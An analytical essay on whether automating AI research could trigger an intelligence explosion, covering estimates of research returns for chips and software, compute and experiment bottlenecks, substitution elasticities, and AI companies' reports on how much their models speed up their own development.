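Past changes in the industry's rate of progress might help separate λ from β. According to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the committee that wrote the industry's roadmap shortened the planned doubling time from three years to two in the late 1990s, partly because the technology allowed it and partly because of competition. This clear acceleration casts doubt on treating growth as a constant 35% a year since 1971. But it doesn't determine λ, because better technology and more research contributed at the same time.

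The time teams need to design comparable chips would be better evidence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) argues that nobody can say how many times faster hardware development has become in forty years without comparing projects of similar complexity, staffing, technology and standards of acceptance. The public record contains no series of such projects. It shows that engineers can now simulate, check and revise their designs faster, but not how much additional research would have sped up any one design.

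## Growth from better software on a fixed stock of chips

A better program can raise effective compute the same day on existing machines, and developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this difference in speed as a reason to look at software first.

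Software research seems to have much lower returns than chip research. The value of r is about 5 for chips, while most central estimates for AI software lie between 0.8 and 2. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

### How one gain leads to the next

The loop can run without people once AI systems can do all the work of the researchers who improve them:

1. The AI researchers find a way to run the same AI with fewer operations.
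2. The same chips now run more copies of it, or a larger and more capable system.
3. This stronger research staff looks for the next gain, which is harder to find than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, then four AIs need four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, progress speeds up, and an endless series of doublings would take eight months in total, just as Yudkowsky's series takes eight years with the same increase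 in work.

The threshold is r = 1, as it is for hardware, because the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run rises in proportion to the software's efficiency.

Many automated researchers could work at once from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that automation would cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six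 months to one or two months.

### Five doublings above and below the threshold

Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days and extra researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 36 days | 30 days | 27 days |
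| Third | 42 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Fourth | 50 days | 30 days | 21 days |
| Fifth | 60 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 2 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| Blow-up | never | never | 9 months |

The fifth doubling takes twice as long as the first at r = 0.8, and less than two-thirds as long at r = 1.2. But the second doubling takes 36 days at r = 0.8 and 27 days at r = 1.2, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to notice that difference. Duplicated effort would bring both cases closer to the middle column.

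Growth can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, in which AI software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### Returns in chess and other software

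In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its progress between 2013 and 2024, and counted every 99-point gain in its rating as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform.

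Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first growth rate by the second gives r = 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the idea-production equation to the whole history, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. This gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple division had therefore overstated r almost threefold. The fitted estimate is below 1, but not significantly so.

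The division can go wrong because it assumes that progress and research have settled into steady growth. In a young field, progress can be much faster than the growth in research could sustain. Chips are a safer case, since their steady growth lasted more than forty years. Most estimates for AI, however, apply the same division to a few years of data.

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

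| Software | Doubling time of efficiency | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

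These figures are weak evidence. Erdil and colleagues started from a very broad assumption, with a 90% range for r from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on a single data point for each field. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, uses an inferred rate of progress instead of a measured one. They inferred it from a paper which found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware doubled every two years.

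### How fast AI algorithms improve

The number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how much computing it takes to run a model of a given ability, but most studies measure how much it takes to train one. Running and training efficiency have improved at similar speeds in at least one field, image recognition, where the first doubled every 15 months and the second every 16 months, according to OpenAI figures cited by Eth and Davidson.

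Tadepalli (2026) combines four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The table's last column shows each rate divided by the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, which Tadepalli estimates at about 2.4-fold a year.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to run a model with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 1.4 |
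| Computing to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8 months | 1.2 |
| Computing to train an image-recognition program to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.1 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on the scale of training, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 8 years | 0.1 |

In a December 2025 study that Tadepalli cites, Anson Ho and colleagues combine the results of many tests into one index of capability. They attribute 0.30 units of the index's yearly growth to software and 0.27 to computing. If the computing used for training grew 4.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, better software would have had the same effect as increasing that computing about fivefold a year.

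Other figures are far higher. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Companies can also use more computing in training to get a smaller model that needs less computing to run. Roughly ten to a hundred times as much training computing cuts the computing needed to run the model tenfold. On a fixed stock of chips, this only moves computing from running models to training them.

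The training figures could also be too low, because they leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it on particular tasks, writing better prompts or connecting it to other programs. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much as using five times the computing power in training, though only on certain tasks.

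### Gains that appear only at large scale

The lowest figure in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers retrained older kinds of language model with and without individual innovations, and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for gains that are the same at every scale.

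The scale-dependent gains came largely from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both would have helped much less if computing power had stayed at its 2012 level, so measured software progress depends partly on hardware growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how this could stop the loop. The usual formula for capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. They consider an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing to use them. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling T alone raises it to 20,000 and doubling both raises it to 40,000, but doubling A alone leaves it at 10,000. With T fixed at this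 level, AI researchers could keep improving their algorithms without raising capability.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were planning to scale up. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different improvements. The stock is already large, so an AI company could use any new algorithm that improves results at today's scale. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found, because no leading AI company has had to work for years with the same amount of computing.

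### Estimates of r for language models

Eth and Davidson started from the value of 1.4 for computer vision. They thought counting improvements made after the main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was that r lies between about 1 and 4. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, so the upper part of the range deserves less weight than the initial 1.4.

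Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as research input and got an r of 1.9 for language models, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.2. They point out that such counts leave out ideas from other fields. The Transformer's residual connections, for example, were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so a broader count would raise r. The effect could be large, because research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli, and dividing by that rate would give an r of more than 4.

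Tadepalli's own estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the figure from running costs and divides the rest equally among the other three.

Tadepalli also changes the model, arguing that any number of copies of a weak AI may be unable to do what one excellent researcher does. In the changed model, AI progress has to reduce the computing each copy needs and also increase the share of research tasks that AI can do. With only the first, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and with only the second, the same computing is spread over more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r for the share of tasks at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

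Both values were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The draws are more useful for showing what an explosion depends on. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

A value of 1.07 is too close to the threshold to establish which side the true value is on, especially since Tadepalli gets it by dividing growth rates, the method that was wrong by a factor of almost three for chess. The periods also don't match, because the staff figures start in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012.

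### Computing for experiments

The most serious objection to these estimates is that AI researchers had more and more computing power for experiments throughout the period. They test ideas by training models, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to more researchers may have come from more chips, and that part would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted computing at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96.

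That correction concerns the past. With fixed chips, only the number of AI researchers grows, and if computing has two-thirds of the weight in research input, doubling the researchers raises that input by just 26%. Efficiency gains then have to be three times as large to keep the loop going, which is equivalent to dividing r by three. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models becomes about 0.6, and the 0.96 becomes about 0.3. All of their estimates fall below 1.

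Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes experiments cheaper too. If a gain in efficiency halves the computing that each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research input doubles after all, and the threshold goes back to r = 1. They add several ways of getting more out of each experiment:

- Researchers can learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.
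- AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the important results are in.
- Work on prompts and fine-tuning takes little computing in the first place.

This is a good reply as long as small experiments remain informative. If a new design shows its advantage only in a very large training run, researchers have to do that run to discover it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would make such gains harder to find as well as to use. Eth and Davidson themselves lower their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when the stock of chips is fixed, and accept that the question is open. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

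Ho and Whitfill think more statistics on past progress will not help much. They suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements each finds. An AI company could do this without waiting for automated researchers.

### How far software alone could go

Even if r starts above 1, it cannot stay there, because software on a fixed set of chips can improve only up to some limit. Eth and Davidson note that r must fall to zero at that limit, and that growth starts to slow once r drops below 1.

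In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the loop many times, drawing random values for uncertain quantities such as the speed-up when automated research begins, the amount of duplicated work, r and the distance to the limit. Their central value for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point.

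Davidson and Houlden conclude that software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years' worth. They assume effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so three years' worth is a thousandfold gain and ten years' worth is a ten-billion-fold gain. Under the faster version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, a ten-billion-fold gain would take about fifty years.

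These odds depend heavily on r and on the distance to the limit of software efficiency. Dividing the central value of r by three to allow for experiments would give 0.4, the bottom of the range. The distance to the limit comes from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient software could become. In a comment on the study, Davidson called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very large explosions more likely. But if software could improve only a millionfold, ten years' worth of progress would be impossible at any speed.

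A software loop that stopped early could still speed up hardware progress. If better software cut the computation needed to run a human-level AI by a factor of a thousand, existing chips could run a thousand times as many AI chip designers, even though the chips would perform no more operations per second than before.

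## The steps that do not speed up with the designers

Within months, better software could multiply the number of AIs designing chips, but a factory would still have to make the chips. Yudkowsky's series omits manufacturing time because it treats every doubling as consisting entirely of thinking time.

Suppose instead that nobody can shorten a fraction f of each two-year doubling, and that the designers think twice as fast each time computing doubles. After n doublings, the next one takes

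2f + 2(1 − f)/2ⁿ years

Each doubling of computing power halves the thinking time but leaves the waiting time unchanged, so the doubling time falls towards 2f years. With f = 0.1, successive doublings take 2 years, 13 months, 8 months and 5 months, eventually approaching 0.2 years. Growth is then close to exponential, with computing power doubling five times a year, a 32-fold increase.

| Fixed fraction f | Final doubling time | Final growth per year | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
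|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (blow-up after 4 years) | none | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.01 | 1 week | 10¹⁵-fold | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | 10 weeks | 32-fold | 5.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 0.25 | 6 months | 4-fold | 8 years | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2-fold | 12 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 20 years | 40 years |

Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast.

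Hyperbolic growth is then only a transition between two exponentials. With f = 0.1, waiting takes up more than half the time of every doubling after the fourth, when computing has grown only 16-fold. The rising difficulty of chip research adds less time than the wait does. If each doubling takes 15% more thinking than the last, as the history of chips suggests, the thousandfold gain takes 6.2 years instead of 5.6.

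But the model gives this result only if the wait is fixed. If it shrank by 10% with every doubling, the infinite series of doublings would again take a finite time, about 5.6 years. So it matters which of the slow steps in making a chip can be shortened.

### From a design to a working data centre

The times in this table are approximate, and many of the steps overlap.

| Step | Time it takes | What would shorten it |
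|---|---|---|
| Designing a leading processor | 2 to 4 years | Mostly thinking and simulation |
| One round of test chips | 3 to 6 months | Priority in the factory; better simulation avoids some rounds |
| Developing a manufacturing process | 2 to 3 years between generations | Thinking, but also test wafers and equipment |
| Building a lithography machine | A year or more | More suppliers, skilled labour or robots |
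| Building and equipping a factory | 2 to 4 years | Capital, construction workers or robots |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | About half a year, or years if it needs a new factory | Capital |
| Supplying power | Months to several years | Capital, permits and equipment |

Faster designers speed up design more directly than any other step. Much of design work is checking that a circuit does what its designers intended, and engineers do most of this checking on computers.

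An advanced test chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps in sequence, and a more intelligent designer can't make a layer of material form faster. Part of the time is spent waiting in queues, though, and factories can reduce it by moving urgent wafers to the front or having spare machines. If a two-year doubling includes two rounds of test chips at four months each, then f, the fraction of the time that doesn't speed up, is a third, and progress can become at most three times as fast. If better simulation makes one round unnecessary, f falls to a sixth and the limit rises to six times.

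Designers may also learn to get more out of each test. Forethought makes a related argument about AI training, that better software means the same abilities from less data as well as less computing. A system that learns from fewer examples might need fewer test wafers to find the cause of a defect. It would still need some, because a simulation can't include a defect whose physics nobody understands.

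New manufacturing methods have taken much longer to develop than the two years in which computing power doubles. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, shipped its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology in 2019. The light sources, mirrors and materials all had to work before the machines were useful. More thinking would surely have helped, but a large part of those thirteen years went into building things and finding out why they failed.

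The time it takes to build a factory depends more on capital and labour. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, began building a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2022 and started mass production there less than three years later. Its first factory in Arizona took more than three years. Robots working around the clock could presumably build faster, if there were enough of them and the factory's equipment arrived in time.

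Sometimes a company can avoid a slow step. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about problems that seem too hard for any computer, lists ways around such barriers, including adding resources or changing the problem. Warehouse owners, for example, put barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are. A new grid connection can take years, but in 2024 the AI company xAI got the first part of its Memphis data centre running in 122 days, with the help of mobile gas turbines. There would not be enough turbines for thousands of companies to do the same.

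Computing power can double quickly even when a step in producing it takes years. A new chip factory takes years to build, yet the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. This was possible because companies work on many factories at once and switch existing ones to AI chips. If each three-year round of construction multiplies computing power by 16, the doubling time is nine months.

In the fixed-fraction model, every pass through the slow steps produces exactly one doubling. Better designers might get more than one doubling from each pass. Suppose every generation takes three years, but the first improves computing 4-fold, the next 16-fold and the one after that 256-fold. Growth is then double-exponential, and it accelerates even though generations arrive no sooner.

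Intel tried to fit more into one generation with its 10-nanometre process. It aimed to raise transistor density 2.7-fold, more than the usual doubling, and reached volume production several years late. Machine engineers might make fewer mistakes. But as long as engineers have to learn from each generation what they need to know for the next, the time per generation will limit growth roughly as in the fixed-fraction model.

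### How far thinking can replace experiments

The model treats waiting and thinking as separate, although researchers can often think harder to avoid an experiment or run more experiments to avoid thinking. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, research keeps getting faster even if only one input grows. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of one input caps the speed of research, however much the other grows.

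A standard formula for the speed of research, Y, with equal weight on research labour L and experimental computing K, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/σ. All three quantities start at 1. If K stays there while L grows without limit, a negative ρ gives a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
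| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The fixed-fraction model is the case ρ = −1, where the total time is the time for thinking plus the time for experiments. With equal weights, f is one half and research can never go more than twice as fast.

Researchers at Epoch AI used this kind of model to argue that a shortage of computing would soon stop a software explosion. They took the value of 0.7 for σ from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher value for AI research:

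- The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who are cleverer or think faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one, progress would be about six times as fast.
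- Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise to make use of whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
- AI developers need only one good route to improvement that doesn't depend on large experiments.

The objection about extrapolation is sound, but it weakens every estimate of σ, including optimistic ones. Software research could plausibly be reorganised within days, but reorganising chip research would often mean buying or building different equipment, which brings back the delays that more thinking was supposed to avoid.

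Davidson also answers the claim that only experiments close to the size of the largest models help improve algorithms. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against an extreme form of the claim, though some of those improvements were useful only because training runs had become so large.

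He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so computing would not seriously limit a software explosion until its later stages. The exact value still matters fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, research is about three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2, and with a million times, it is more than forty times as fast. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training computing could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

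AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They expected experiments to be a bottleneck and thought abundant machine labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If these figures are upper limits, ρ lies between −1 and about −0.23 in the formula with equal weights, just outside Davidson's range. But the researchers may not have been imagining unlimited labour, in which case their guesses fit a higher ρ.

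### The attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

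Their baseline version uses raw computing as the input. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went along with 2.6% more research computing per employee, so σ is 2.58. At that value, research labour could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The other version counts experiments near the size of the leading models by dividing a company's research computing by its training computing. As models grew, these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

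The two versions imply different conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, returns to research, r, need only exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, each improvement must make the next one easier to find, in which case even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. Their calculation leaves out Eth and Davidson's point that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If so, growth can accelerate even when σ is below 1.

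Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, which is a serious problem for a study of how companies vary it. Whitfill and Wu also estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

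The baseline estimate also has problems. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right input. And when Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of computing in a robustness check, σ was 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, though not clearly different from 1. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the baseline, but the two point estimates give opposite answers on whether computing imposes a ceiling.

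σ may also not stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists five inputs that could become scarce as AI improves: human labour, computing for experiments, computing for running AI researchers, data, and computing for training. The feedback can be strong while all five are plentiful and weaken when one runs short, so progress that accelerates today could stop accelerating after a few more doublings.

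None of this measures substitution in chip research. Simulation can replace some test wafers, but better software can't make a physical experiment a thousand times cheaper.

### The hardest task to automate

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines a similar problem in which people still have to do some of the work. In the model, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the remaining tasks account for a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast output grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago.

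Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5 and one task accounts for 2% of total costs. Making that task free raises output by only about 2%, because the other 98% of the work remains. Making half of all the work free doubles output, as in the fixed-fraction model. An economy can therefore have machines that are superhuman at many things without growing explosively.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti returned to the subject in 2026, using the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because people still do some of the essential tasks.

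Tadepalli applies the same idea to AI research and gets a less pessimistic result. If people do the fraction h of research tasks and machine labour for the others is unlimited, research capacity can reach at most h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people alone could achieve. With his central value for σ of 0.61, the limits are:

- about 6-fold when machines can do half of the tasks
- about 370-fold when they can do 90%
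- about 134,000-fold when they can do 99%

These limits are high partly because, when machines take over 90% of the tasks, the whole human staff can work on the other 10%. If the tasks could not substitute for one another (σ = 0), the limit at 90% would be only tenfold, the same as in the fixed-fraction model with f = 0.1. The time a wafer spends in a furnace is a worse obstacle than a task that needs people, because assigning more staff doesn't shorten it.

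Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In Tadepalli's model, research can accelerate without full automation if the share of work left to humans shrinks fast enough. On his figures, each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete lets it do about 60% of the research work it could not do before. In 80% of his simulations, the efficiency of AI researchers limits research more than the remaining human tasks do.

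But these figures come from 96 software and research tasks, and longer tasks may include skills that become automatable at a different rate. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training. It is therefore a weak guide to chip production, where the hardest task might be aligning a mirror or finding a contaminant in a factory. If machines could do everything except make enough lithography mirrors, the supply of mirrors would limit chip output.

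### Three loops with different delays

A slow step in one part of the process need not hold back the others. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate the feedback from AI to computing into three loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms that run on existing chips | Days to months, for experiments and training |
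| Chip technology | The performance of each new chip | Months to years, for design, testing and new processes |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Years, for factories, equipment and power |

The chip technology loop is slower than the software loop, but a new design can often use an existing factory. Chip production is the slowest because it involves the most physical work. Closing the loop completely would take robots that can build factories, power stations and more robots.

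Even when the fastest loop cannot produce acceleration alone, the slower loops can add enough to produce it. Suppose software has an r of 0.8, which is too low for acceleration on fixed chips. Suppose also that each doubling of research input gives 0.5 doublings of performance per chip, a tenth of the historical figure for hardware. The two gains multiply, so each doubling of research input raises effective computing by 1.3 doublings, which is enough for acceleration.

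The benefit of faster chip design arrives late, so software might improve quickly for a year and then slow down until better chips reached data centres and a larger number of machine researchers found further improvements. Measured over a few months, this would look like a failed explosion, but over a decade growth could be faster than exponential.

Even if chips don't improve, making more of them each year can let more AI researchers run, which helps offset the growing difficulty of both software and chip research. This loop also depends the most on money. To build its own chip factories, an AI company has to earn enough from the earlier gains to pay for construction, or persuade investors that it will.

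## How much machines already speed up their own improvement

Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build the next AI systems. If this feedback is strong, doubling times should shrink as machines do more of the work. They should also shrink by more than growth in spending and staff can explain, because a company that doubles its research staff may speed up without any help from machines.

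*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces the test to one number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before growth visibly accelerates. In Moravec's mixed case, for example, machines that contribute a tenth as much as people make growth only 10% faster. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, perhaps because a company has just bought a lot of chips.

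### Chips that help to design chips

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a learning system, which Google later named AlphaChip, could lay out the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found in 2023 that commercial software and an older search technique often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the training runs in which the system learns from other chips, and had given it far less computing power. This dispute hardly matters for the question of feedback, because the methods being compared are all programs. But layout is only one stage of chip design. If it takes three months of a three-year project, doing it instantly makes the whole project about 9% faster.

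AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs by having a language model propose changes and keeping the versions that score best in an automatic test. Google reports that it found a scheduling rule that frees 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity and a faster routine that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. At recent rates, the price-performance of AI chips rises by 0.7% in about six days, and training efficiency rises by 1% in three or four days. The faster routine is an example of a feedback loop, because Gemini models proposed the code that now speeds up their own training. But doubling the pace of training-efficiency gains would take about a hundred such improvements a year.

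The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that feedback loops like this are old and have not led to runaway growth. His main example, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, is Intel, which designs its processors on computers that get faster as its processors do. Faster processors help Intel design better ones by allowing more sophisticated simulations and letting software take over more of the engineers' work. Sullivan had made much the same point in 1998. Naam added that Intel and Google were growing more slowly as they got larger, because negative feedback counteracts positive feedback. Vinding thinks that even a million times as many software designers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

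Slowing sales are weak evidence about chips, since sales depend on demand. The roughly constant doubling time of transistor counts is much better evidence for Naam's view. The usual reply, from Yudkowsky, is that people still did the thinking and so remained the limiting input. Clock speeds give this reply some support. They stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, yet transistor counts kept growing, which would be odd if engineers had mostly been waiting for long calculations that can only run one step at a time. Engineers might still have been held up by calculations that can run in parallel.

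Bloom and colleagues measured the 18-fold rise in research effort in engineers' wages and did not adjust for the growing power of the engineers' computers. If those computers made each engineer ten times as productive, research input really rose 180-fold, and the returns to research, r, fall from about 5 to 2.9. To bring r down to the threshold of 1, computers would have to have made each engineer about 165,000 times as productive. Naam is right that the feedback has existed all along, and counting it weakens the case for hyperbolic growth in hardware, but the Intel example doesn't come close to removing that case.

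### What the AI companies report

In AI research the feedback is newer and looks larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the coding agent Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

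Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an agent may write a long program where a person would have written a short one or none. Asking staff is not much better: in an early 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed they had been 20% faster. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

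OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold over the six months to July 2026. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure OpenAI's inputs. They make a speed-up more plausible, but they also mean that any speed-up comes partly from spending more.

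In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts, or extrapolations of METR's benchmark results, would predict. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of actual work, which automatically scored benchmarks tend to leave out. He used little data from Anthropic because it has not released the same kind of detail.

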